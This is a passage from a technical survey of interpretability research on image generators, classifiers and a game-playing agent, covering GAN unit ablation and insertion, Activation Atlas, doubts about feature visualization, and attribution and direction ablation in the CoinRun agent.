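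Objects usually depended on several units, and there were again far too many possible sets to test them all. Bau and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between "in" and "out" with a mask α that has a value from 0 to 1 for every unit. With r for the original activations, the two interventions become

- partial ablation: (1 − α) × r
- partial insertion: α × k + (1 − α) × r

A unit with α = 0 stays as it was, and one with α = 1 goes all the way to zero or to k. Because small changes in α produce small changes in the result, a program can improve the mask step by step by following the gradient. It minimizes

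−δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂

The first term rewards a large causal effect, the second penalizes large masks, and λ sets the balance between them. The search starts from the IoU scores, so units that match the object begin with higher values. Bau and colleagues kept the 20 units with the highest values at the end of the search.

### Repairing flawed images

GANs of that time often produced artifacts, such as smears or impossible textures. To reduce them, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most activated each unit in the fourth layer, picked out 20 units whose images had obvious artifacts, and switched those units off. Finding the units took about ten minutes and required no search for a mask.

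They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, with lower scores being better. Ablating the 20 units reduced the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People who compared each repaired image with the original preferred the repaired one 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% for images with random units ablated. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a summary the group published a year later, gives different figures. The FID falls from 52.87 to 32.11 and the preference is 79.0%, but the relative improvement is similar.

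The random control suggests that the gain didn't come from simply removing units, whichever they were. However, the FID test used 10,000 images that strongly activated the 20 units, so it measured improvement in the worst-affected images. An average image would presumably improve less.

Bau and colleagues also tried to choose the units automatically, by computing a separate FID for the images that most activated each unit. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among those chosen by hand. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021), Tousi, Jeong and colleagues retested this method on three Progressive GANs, using 1,000 flawed images from each. They compared it with their own method, in which they trained a classifier on hand-labelled flawed and normal images, used a heat map to locate the flaws, and chose the units that best overlapped with them.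 The table shows the FID after each treatment.

| Treatment | Churches | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 61.17 | 36.16 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 67.46 | 42.10 |
| Units with the worst FID ablated | 40.66 | 48.48 | 44.37 |
| Units that overlap with flaws ablated | 32.82 | 44.93 | 35.40 |
| Units that overlap with flaws weakened in several layers | 23.96 | 40.71 | 34.71 |
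| Normal images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.15 | 29.80 |

The automatic version improved churches and bedrooms but made faces worse, more so than random ablation did. Tousi and colleagues worked in the sixth layer and did not use hand-picked units, so this does not exactly repeat the original experiment. But it shows that the choice of units matters a great deal. For instance, the unit with the fifth-worst FID in the church generator was active on images that looked natural.

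Tousi and colleagues also found that each kind of flaw involved several units. Ablating 15 hand-picked units removed a certain texture error, but neither automatic method did, because the top 20 units did not include all those involved. Ablating more units removed more flaws but also damaged trees and buildings. Even after correction with the best method, people classed roughly half of the images as flawed. Some of the method's successes were also dubious, because it removed a person's glasses along with the flaw.

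### Objects that disappear and objects that only shrink

For ordinary objects, Bau and colleagues used the masks. In a generator of conference rooms, ablating 20 units per class removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

The outcome also depended on the type of scene. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but removing them from bedrooms was as hard as removing tables from conference rooms. In some scenes, a visually similar object such as a painting replaced the window. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are harder to remove when they appear more consistently in the training images of a scene, as chairs do in conference rooms, which nearly always have them but may or may not have curtains.

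A simpler possible explanation is that 20 units are too few for some objects. If 65 units match sofas, 45 remain after the ablation. Both explanations could be true, because a network may well use more units for objects that are always present. Comparing classes at a fixed 20 units cannot distinguish between them.

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues again removed objects, but chose units only by how well they matched the object. Ablating the 20 units in the fourth layer that best matched trees removed 53.3% of tree pixels from 10,000 generated images of churches. Walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden parts of buildings. The researchers take this as a sign that the generator computes more of the scene than the final image shows. But the later layers ran again after the ablation, and may have filled the gaps with walls and windows only then.

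### Doors in walls, but not in the sky

To insert doors, Bau and colleagues took 20 units that cause doors in the church generator and set them to the same fixed values at one position of the grid. If that position was on a building, a door usually appeared, and its size, orientation, material and style suited the building. This worked particularly well where there was already a window, and a door that was already there grew larger. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree.

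The units therefore contribute something closer to a cue for a door than a finished picture of one, and the result depends on the surroundings. To find where the cue is lost, Bau and colleagues measured how much the insertion changed each later layer. The change grew from layer to layer up to a peak at layer 12, and it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. This shows that later layers suppress the door where it does not fit. The 2018 paper lists how they do so among its open questions.

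The same ablation or insertion can therefore have a large effect in one image and none in another, which an average causal effect does not show. For doors, the average combines walls, where activating the units works well, with sky, where it has no effect.

### How far the causal claim holds

The interventions can show causation, which the matching cannot. A generator is a deterministic calculation, so if doors appear when 20 units change and everything else at that layer stays the same, the change caused the doors. The interventions do not show whether the network normally makes doors this way, or whether other units could also produce them.

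In a generator of kitchen images, unit 314 matched windows. In the 2020 paper, a simple threshold on the unit's peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window (guessing gives 50%). But many images had large windows even when unit 314 was inactive, so other units can evidently produce them too.

The constant k affects whether insertion resembles normal operation. For each class, Bau and colleagues set k to each unit's average activation at places where the object is present. This is a reasonable choice, but when the network generates an image normally, the units vary together around these averages, so a combination of 20 averages may never occur. The 2020 paper instead used the value that each unit exceeds only 1% of the time, and chose its 20 door units by IoU. Doors again appeared on buildings and almost never in trees or sky, which suggests that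 this finding does not depend on the exact constant.

The weakest part of the method may be the segmentation model, which decides whether an object is present. Its average IoU on objects was only 23.4% when tested against human labels, and it does worse on images unlike the photographs it was trained on. When Bau and colleagues dissected an older GAN that produced distorted bedrooms, they got units for "sky", "ground" and "building", so they excluded the units that were most active on unrealistic images. Interventions can also produce strange images. Because the search for a mask uses the segmentation model's output as its target, it could in principle find units that make the model detect doors that aren't there. The published pictures do show added doors and missing curtains, so such errors are not the main explanation for the results, but they make the exact percentages less certain.

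### Single channels in StyleGAN2

Soon afterwards, researchers found that changing one number was often enough in another GAN, StyleGAN2. It has a separate "style" parameter for each channel, which scales the channel across the whole image. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) computed which pixels change when each parameter changes slightly, and compared these areas with a segmentation of the image. They counted a channel as local if it affected the same kind of region, such as hair or mouth, in most of 1,000 images.

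The researchers tested 6,048 channels in a generator of faces and found that 1,871 were local. The car generator had 913 local channels and the bedroom generator had 421. Raising or lowering one channel could show or hide an ear, while another channel changed the ear's shape and a third added an earring. For each region, the researchers judged that between four and ten of the ten most local channels controlled something meaningful.

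This is finer control than 20 units per object, but the two results do not conflict. Wu and colleagues mostly changed details of existing objects, such as the colour of a bed cover, while Bau and colleagues tried to remove whole objects. The networks also differ in design, since StyleGAN2 has a dedicated control for each channel. Control was much less clean when Wu and colleagues varied the numbers from which the network calculates the style parameters. Each of those numbers affects whole layers.

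### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the leading image generators. They start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps, usually guided by a text prompt. The same neurons run at every step, so an experimenter has to decide when to intervene as well as where. *DiT2MoE* (2026) found that neurons' contributions in Qwen-Image, a recent diffusion model, vary between steps and between parts of the image.

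Much of the work on neurons in these models aims to remove unwanted content. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) report a direct counterpart of the conference-room experiment in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*. They looked for the neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.5 that most affect how well the image matches a given word in the prompt, and set them to zero. Zeroing 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style but also damaged unrelated images, such as a realistic portrait of a man. After they zeroed 14 neurons for "Dog", the model could still draw dogs. Mansi and colleagues conclude that the neurons for Van Gogh also serve other concepts, and that information about dogs is spread across the network. They give example images but no counts, though the results are consistent with what happened to tables and chairs in the conference-room experiment.

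Memorized images raise a similar problem. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reported that individual neurons were responsible for reproducing particular training images, and proposed removing those neurons to prevent this permanently. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) showed that removing the neurons stops the original prompt from producing the image, but the image remains in the model and other inputs can still produce it.

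Some channels affect the whole image. In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) studied channels with exceptionally large activations in five recent diffusion models. Zeroing a few of these ruined the images, while zeroing the same number of channels with the smallest average activations did little. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because zeroing a large activation is a much bigger change than zeroing a tiny one. A second experiment avoids this problem. Turri and colleagues generated two images from the same noise with different prompts, and copied the large activations from the first run into the second, a form of activation patching. The second image moved towards the first prompt but kept much of its own content. This shows that the channels carry information about the particular image and are not just needed to keep the network working.

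Many researchers no longer intervene on neurons. According to *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), recent methods target single weights, neurons, whole blocks of layers, or features, which are directions that a second network learns from the activations. *FairFlow* (2026) summarizes other research that applied causal mediation analysis to whole layers and other large components. Early studies found visual attributes spread across the model, and later work traced some of them to a small fraction of the layers.

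Newer experiments on features also use more careful methods to judge the results. *D-Scope* (2026) suppresses a feature for an artistic style and compares the image with one made from the same prompt and noise but with a mismatched feature suppressed. It includes only styles that its automatic judge can recognize at least 80% of the time. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) had people label images from ten experiments on the model FLUX.1 without knowing which images had been altered. The researchers used attribution to find the earlier features that feed a target feature, then strengthened or weakened those earlier features. When the model tended to give an object the wrong colour, changing the traced features corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features that were only active at the same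 time. The cases came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features, so they show that such control is possible but not how often it works.

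## Mapping combinations of neurons: Activation Atlas

Inserting a door into a generated church took 20 units, and classifiers also use their neurons in combination. *Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) compares neurons to the letters of the alphabet. The 26 letters are enough to write any English word, but looking at words reveals far more about what English can express. Similarly, pictures of each neuron would in theory cover everything a layer can represent, but they would not show which neurons the network tends to use together.

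A layer has far too many possible combinations of neurons for anyone to look at them all, so Carter and colleagues took those that occur when the network processes photographs. Researchers could already visualize these combinations for one photograph at a time. With the Activation Atlas, Carter and colleagues tried to give an overview of the combinations across many photographs.

### From a million photographs to one map

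Carter and colleagues took InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet, and ran a million of its training photographs through it. For each photograph, they chose a random position away from the edges and kept the values of all the neurons in a layer at that position. Together these values form an activation vector. If the layer has 512 neurons, the vector is a list of 512 numbers, or a point in 512-dimensional space.

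A program called UMAP then laid out the million vectors on a flat map, placing similar ones near each other. The researchers drew a grid over the map, averaged the vectors in each cell, and used feature visualization to make an icon for each average.

To visualize a direction v, a program normally adjusts an image so as to maximize the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector that the image produces. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. An image can therefore score well by activating one neuron very strongly, even if v combines several. Carter and colleagues gave more weight to the angle between the vectors:

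objective = (h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ × ‖v‖)ⁿ = (h · v) × (cosine of the angle between h and v)ⁿ

Here ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the vectors, and the cosine is 1 when they point the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that v = (1, 1), an equal mixture of two neurons. An image with h = (6, 0) has a dot product of 6 with v, and one with h = (2, 2) has a dot product of 4. With n = 2, multiplying by the squared cosine gives the first image a score of 6 × 0.5 = 3 and the second a score of 4 × 1 = 4, so the image that activates both neurons equally now ranks higher.

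Each cell also has a label, the class that it supports most. The score behind the label comes from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. It is gradient times activation, summed over all the neurons at one position:

attribution to class c = h · ∇ₕ logit_c = Σᵢ hᵢ × ∂logit_c/∂hᵢ

For the ear and snout neurons of the imaginary Labrador classifier, the formula gives 6 + 2 = 8. This differs from the actual logit of 4 because the formula is a linear approximation.

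InceptionV1 includes max pooling steps, which pass on only the highest activation among neighbouring positions. An ordinary gradient therefore gives all the credit to that position, even if its activation is only slightly higher than the others, and the scores become noisy. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* instead divides the gradient among the positions in proportion to their activations.

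The label on a cell reflects the average attribution of all its vectors, so it shows which class the combination tends to support across many photographs. In mixed5b, the last layer before the logits, the attribution for a given photograph needs no approximation because the logits depend linearly on the activations. In early layers, the average attributions are tiny and the labels are fairly arbitrary.

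### Fireboats and streetcars

In the atlas of mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, the icons change gradually from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then to bare ground, beaches and open water. Other regions show text, people and fruit. The water icons contain no animals, but their labels include "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus", so the network apparently uses water as evidence for animals that live in it.

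Atlases of successive layers show combinations separating and merging. Mixed4a has one vague region for mammals, but by mixed4b people and other animals have separated. In mixed4c, sand and water are separate, and both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, some icons show sand and water together.

To study a single class, Carter and colleagues faded out every icon that contributed little to it. For "fireboat" in mixed4d, an upper-middle layer, this left three regions, showing windows, cranes and water. The window region supports "fireboat" strongly, but "streetcar" even more. The network can distinguish the two classes by their surroundings, since water favours "fireboat" and buildings favour "streetcar". Carter and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example for brevity.

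The example also shows why a list of the neurons or combinations with the highest attribution can explain a decision poorly. Windows would rank high for a fireboat, but they don't explain why the network classifies the image as "fireboat" rather than "streetcar". Explaining that requires the difference between the attributions for the two classes.

### A whale, a baseball and a shark

Carter and colleagues built a second kind of atlas to compare two classes. It places each combination of neurons horizontally by how much more it supports one class than the other, and vertically so that similar combinations sit at similar heights. They kept combinations with a large attribution to either class, even those that supported a third class more, because excluding these would have removed the most surprising cases.

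One of these came from comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark". *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019), Google's announcement of the work, describes the expected water and triangular fins in the shark's atlas, along with something that looks like a baseball. The combination of neurons behind that icon supports several classes of ball, "baseball" most strongly. Apparently it responds both to the red stitching on a white ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

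To test this, the researchers pasted a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top prediction changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the top prediction became "baseball".

They found similar cases. A combination that supports "steam locomotive" also supports "scuba diver", presumably because it responds to round, shiny air tanks. Noodles support "wok" over "frying pan", and Carter and colleagues suspect this is because the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. Unlike the baseball example, this one involves no visual confusion.

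To measure how often such tricks work, the researchers tested ten patches, each on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class about 2 times in 5. Choosing the best of the four corners and the best size for each photograph raised the rate to about 1 in 2. Success varied widely between patches. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, written by two of the same researchers, reports that the noodles worked 45% of the time and some other patches up to 93%.

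The researchers compared each patch with a patch of random noise, because a patch might succeed merely by covering part of the whale. This control doesn't show what an arbitrary vivid object would do in the same corner, but a mere distraction would be unlikely to produce the particular wrong answer that the atlas had suggested. The researchers concede that not every comparison between classes yields such a patch, that they tested only one model, and that patches optimized by computer to fool a network work far more reliably.

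In all these experiments, the researchers changed the photograph and let the network run without directly altering any neuron. In the terms of mediation analysis, they measured the total effect of adding a baseball. That effect confirms a prediction that would have been hard to make without the atlas. But a baseball changes the values of many neurons in every layer, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect passes through the combination of neurons shown in the icon.

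Activation patching could measure this. An experimenter would run the network on the unaltered whale photograph, set only that combination to the value it takes when the baseball is present, and check whether the answer still changes to "great white shark". In a second run, the experimenter would keep the baseball in the photograph and hold the combination at its value from the unaltered photograph.

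### What the map leaves out

The atlas shows only combinations that occur in the sample. Carter and colleagues usually sampled a million activation vectors, though 100,000 were often enough. They drew them from the training set because they wanted to know what the network had learned there, so the atlas would miss combinations that arise only in other kinds of image. The atlas also doesn't show how neurons combine. Each icon stands for a mixture of hundreds of neurons, but the map doesn't show which ones it shares with other icons or what a new mixture would look like.

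The layout depends on choices with no single right answer. UMAP and t-SNE, a similar program, can produce different maps from the same data, and so can different settings of either one. Grid size also matters because averaging over a large cell can hide an important feature. Carter and colleagues tried grouping the vectors with standard clustering methods instead, but found the resulting pictures less interpretable, which they acknowledge is a subjective judgement.

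*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which also uses UMAP, lists two common faults of the method: it doesn't preserve the large-scale arrangement of the data, and it makes the data look about equally dense everywhere even when they are not. A reader of an atlas can therefore put some trust in which icons are neighbours, but much less in the distance between, say, the fruit and the people. Smooth paths across the map, such as one from a single fruit to a pile, also deserve less trust, because Carter and colleagues traced them after making the map and did not know what they correspond to in the original space.

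Similar features also appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers, so a reader can't follow a combination of neurons from one layer to the next. The same problem makes it hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks.

An ordinary atlas is organized by a layer's activations, with attribution added afterwards as a label. The "feature attribution atlas" in *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) is instead organized by attribution to a single feature. It groups images by how much the layer's activations excite or inhibit that feature, then makes an icon for each position on the map.

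### Doubts about feature visualization

Every icon in an atlas is an optimized image. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't trust your eyes* that such images are often a poor guide to how a network processes photographs. If they are, people may misread the atlas. A visualization that captures what makes a network classify an image as a cat should activate much the same neurons in the layers before the output as a photograph of a cat does.

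They tested this on InceptionV1. For each class, they made an image that maximized the class's output, and measured in every layer how well the activations it produced correlated with those from photographs of the class. They scaled this similarity so that 1 is the level between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the level between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a cat photograph's activations were about as similar to those of the "cat" visualization as to those of a pizza photograph. It rose only in the last third.

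Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can conclude from such images. Let f(x) be a neuron's activation on image x, and suppose that visualization works perfectly and supplies the images with the highest and lowest activation, along with the values f_max and f_min. A person who knows only this can guess the midpoint for every other image, and will never be wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

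According to the theorem, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any network, there is another with the same two extremes but such different values in between that the method must fail badly on at least one of them. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Guarantees are possible only with strong extra knowledge about the function.

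This result covers the worst case, so visualizations may still be informative for most networks that people train. The experiment on InceptionV1 is more worrying in practice, though it doesn't apply directly to an atlas. Geirhos and colleagues maximized one class output at a time, which leaves the rest of the network almost unconstrained. An atlas icon has to match a whole vector of activations in a hidden layer, which is a tighter constraint, although the layers before that one remain unconstrained.

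They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualizations without noticeably changing its behaviour on ordinary images. They advise using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside real images. The baseball experiment roughly fits this advice, since its hypothesis came from the atlas and was tested on photographs.

Another doubt is whether people can tell from optimized images what causes a neuron to respond. The images are supposed to show this cause, and not what merely appears alongside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, covering a different square in each copy. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel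 more. If they understood what the channel responded to, they should have known which covered square reduced the activation more.

Participants given nine optimized images as a guide chose correctly about 67% of the time, where chance was 50%. They did equally well with nine strongly activating photographs or a mixture of the two, and still reached 60% with no guide. The optimized images therefore helped a little, but there was no sign that they gave the special causal insight that was supposed to justify them. In an earlier study, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants had to say which of two different photographs activated a channel strongly, and real photographs were a better guide than optimized images. That comparison may favour photographs somewhat, because the test images were strongly activating photographs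 too.

Many researchers have responded by trying to make better images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) argues that feature visualization has seen limited adoption because it relies on tricks and works poorly on deeper networks, and presents a method called MACO to address this. Any image can be broken down into waves of different widths. MACO fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of natural images and lets the optimization change only how the waves line up. This keeps out some unnatural patterns but does not make every network readable. In a study with human participants, *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) found a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, harder to interpret than two convolutional networks.

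*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations in several layers have about the same distribution as they do on real reference images, such as photographs of the class. It doesn't maximize any activation. The method is relevant to the same gap between optimized images and photographs as the work of Geirhos and colleagues, though the paper was not written as a reply to them.

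They checked whether ResNet-50 assigned each image to the class it was supposed to represent. They also ran the images through CLIP, a separate model that was trained on captioned pictures and wasn't used to make the images.

| Images | Recognized by ResNet-50 | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard feature visualization | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1% |

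The first row is remarkable because the standard method optimizes the same output that determines ResNet-50's predicted class. In a study, 58 participants also rated VITAL's images higher and described them more accurately.

Because VITAL copies statistics from real photographs, it can also copy whatever usually appears with the feature. For example, the image for a neuron that detects birds' beaks might be full of grass. To prevent this, Görgün and colleagues weight the activations by an attribution score, so that features irrelevant to the neuron count for less. The image is then only as trustworthy as the attribution, whereas older visualizations did not depend on reference photographs or attribution scores.

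Feature visualization and atlases remain in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to picture the neurons that contribute to a prediction, as one step towards an explanation in words. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) builds atlases for transformers that classify images of human tissue. Someone still has to judge the pictures, usually by inspecting them manually, as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes. That paper proposes checking whether a description of a neuron matches what the neuron does.

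Real images need checking as well, because each position in a vision transformer receives information from the whole image, so the place where a feature is active may not contain what activated it. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature that seems to respond to an open, roaring mouth but also needs the eyes and nose. They used attribution to find the patches that drive each feature. When inserted into images, these patches restored or suppressed the feature's activation more effectively than the patches where it was most active. Like the baseball experiment, this test changes the image, but it measures the effect on the hidden feature itself.

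## Finding and removing what a game-playing agent sees: Understanding RL Vision

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) tested a network that plays a video game by editing its weights, whereas Carter and colleagues changed only the photograph in the baseball experiment. Hilton and colleagues used attribution to find out which objects matter to the network, made it worse at detecting one kind of object, and counted how often the agent died as a result.

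### The game and the agent

The network learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. Here the agent is the network, which controls the player's character. The game is CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin, the only reward, at the far right. Enemies, buzzsaws and lava lie in between, and touching any of them is fatal. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program can always generate new levels, so the agent gains little by memorizing them.

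At each time step, the network receives one image of 64 × 64 pixels and has no memory of earlier ones. Two grey squares in the top left corner show how fast the character is moving, which a still image would not reveal. Nine of the network's ten outputs determine the policy, the probability of choosing each of the nine actions. The tenth is the value function, an estimate of future reward, discounted by a factor of 0.999 for each time step until the reward arrives. Since the coin is the only reward, the value is roughly the probability of completing the level, with a small deduction for distance. If the agent is certain to collect the coin in 100 steps, the value is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

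After about 2 billion time steps of training, the agent failed only about 1 in 200 levels. Hilton and colleagues had simplified an existing design from 12 convolutional layers to five. This concentrated the object detectors in the third layer, which has 32 channels, and nearly all of their analysis concerns that layer. In a deeper network, these detectors would have been spread over several layers and harder to find.

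### Integrated gradients in a hidden layer

Gradient times activation overrated the floppy-ear neuron because it used only the slope at the neuron's actual value. Integrated gradients averages the slope from zero to that value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to score a network's inputs, such as pixels. Hilton and colleagues applied it to the activations of a hidden layer.

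Let a be the list of all activations in the layer for an image x, and let F(a) be the value that the rest of the network computes from them. The score of neuron i at one position is

attribution of neuron i = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the activations grow in proportion from zero to their actual values, and the integral is the average gradient over this path. In the Labrador example, where L = max(0, 3e + 2s − 4) with e = 2 and s = 1, the expression 3e + 2s − 4 becomes 8α − 4 along the path. This is negative for the first half, so the ear neuron's gradient is 0 there and 3 in the second half. The average is 1.5, which gives the ear neuron a score of 2 × 1.5 = 3. The snout neuron's score is 1 × 1 = 1. These scores add up to 4, the actual logit, whereas the scores from gradient times activation add up to 8.

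The scores always add up in this way. When α increases slightly, F(αa) changes at the rate Σᵢ aᵢ × ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa), and the scores collect exactly these changes along the path. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, their total is the difference between the two ends:

Σᵢ attribution of neuron i = F(a) − F(0) = V(x) − F(0)

Here V(x) is the network's value for the image, and the baseline F(0) is the value when every neuron in the layer is at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores explain the whole output. In the CoinRun network, F(0) was of the same order of magnitude as the average value. The scores therefore explain why the agent's prospects are better or worse than at this baseline. Hilton and colleagues call positive scores "good news" and negative ones "bad news".

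Understanding RL Vision approximates the integral coarsely, by averaging the gradient at ten points (α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise users to check the total.

### Conductance and internal influence

Other researchers had already extended attribution to hidden neurons. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance, the measure that Ghorbani and Zou later compared with their Shapley scores. It fades in the image instead of the activations, starting from a black picture x′, and adds up the attribution that flows from the pixels xᵢ through a neuron y:

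conductance of y = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this equals

∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

which is integrated gradients on the hidden layer, along the path that the activations take as the image brightens. Conductance thus differs from the method of Hilton and colleagues only in its path and baseline. Its path contains only activations that some darkened version of the image produces. Scaling the activations directly is simpler, but it can pass through combinations that no image would produce.

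*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) defines a neuron's internal influence as the average gradient of the output with respect to that neuron over a chosen set of inputs, without multiplying by the activation. The set can be a single image or all images of a class, and the output can be the difference between two class scores. When the output was the difference between the "sports car" and "convertible" scores, the most influential unit in one layer of a VGG16 classifier responded to the car's roof.

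Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. If a neuron goes from 0 to −1 and the output copies it, the output falls by 1. Conductance is then −1, but internal influence is +1. Both values are correct, but they measure different things. Internal influence is positive because raising the neuron would raise the output, while conductance is negative because the neuron's actual change lowered it.

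Dhamdhere and colleagues removed channels of GoogLeNet one at a time on 100 ImageNet photographs and compared each method's score for a channel with the resulting fall in the top class's logit. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for internal influence. They warn that this test favours gradient times activation, because removing one channel at a time is so similar to taking a gradient. They also trained small classifiers to distinguish five classes using only the five channels that each method ranked highest. The classifiers reached 68.9% accuracy with conductance, 56.9% with gradient times activation and 48.5% with internal influence.

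### From 32 channels to a few objects

Attribution gives a score to every channel at every position in every image, which is far too much to inspect. Hilton and colleagues condensed the scores with non-negative matrix factorization. They sampled a few thousand images from the agent's play and arranged the scores in a table M, with a column for each channel and a row for each position in each image. The method approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

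M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a direction, given as 32 weights, one per channel. W records how strongly each direction is present at each position. Neither matrix can have negative entries, so directions cannot cancel each other out. Since attributions can be negative, the researchers separated their positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows.

Most of the resulting directions were close to single channels, so the factorization mainly picked out the channels that mattered. When Hilton and colleagues limited the factorization to four directions, they got one for buzzsaws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for enemies moving right or the character itself. Factorizing the activations gave less useful results, because a channel can be very active without affecting the value.

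The researchers wrote the labels by hand after looking at the image patches that activated each direction most. Feature visualization gave only clouds of colour in this layer. The labels are simplifications. For example, the coin direction also responds strongly to the grey square that shows horizontal speed when the character is running right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the image, so one direction can detect two unrelated things in different places.

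### A hidden buzzsaw and an imaginary one

Hilton and colleagues overlaid the scores on recordings of the game, with one colour per direction, to study the agent's mistakes. In one failed level, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air. The agent had no memory of the buzzsaw, so it steered too far to the right, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late to avoid.

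To find errors in the value function, Hilton and colleagues searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. At one such moment, the value dropped from 94% to 85% for a single time step. The character was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, and the buzzsaw direction gave it a large negative score. A real buzzsaw in the same image had a smaller score. They concluded that the network had mistaken the character for a buzzsaw. The error was too brief to affect what the agent did.

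This diagnosis is plausible but is supported only by attribution. In the same image, most directions had both large positive and large negative scores, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. Ablating the buzzsaw direction only at the character's position would have tested the diagnosis directly. If it is right, the value should return to about 94%.

### Making the agent partly blind

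Hilton and colleagues did test the directions themselves, by removing one from the network for good. For a direction v, they built the projection matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Multiplying a list of activations a by P subtracts the part that lies along v:

Pa = a − v × (v · a) / ‖v‖²

They multiplied the weights of the next convolutional layer by P, so that this layer ignores the direction at every position in every image.

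If v is exactly one channel, this is the same as setting that channel to zero. For example, if three channels have activations (5, 3, 1), then v = (0, 1, 0) gives (5, 0, 1). With v = (0.1, 1, 0), which leans slightly towards the first channel, the result is about (4.65, −0.47, 1). The second channel almost disappears and the others hardly change. Because the directions in the CoinRun network were close to single channels, each edit was nearly an ordinary ablation of one channel out of 32.

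The researchers made one version of the agent without the buzzsaw direction and another without the direction for enemies moving left. They also ran the original agent in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. Each test covered 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed, by the object that killed it.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
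|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy direction | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit made the expected kind of death about 30 times as common. The two edits also serve as controls for each other. Each removed one direction from the same layer, but only one increased deaths by buzzsaw, so that increase was not just due to general damage to the network. These results are stronger evidence than the attributions alone, and they cover the agent's behaviour over whole levels as well as its output for single images.

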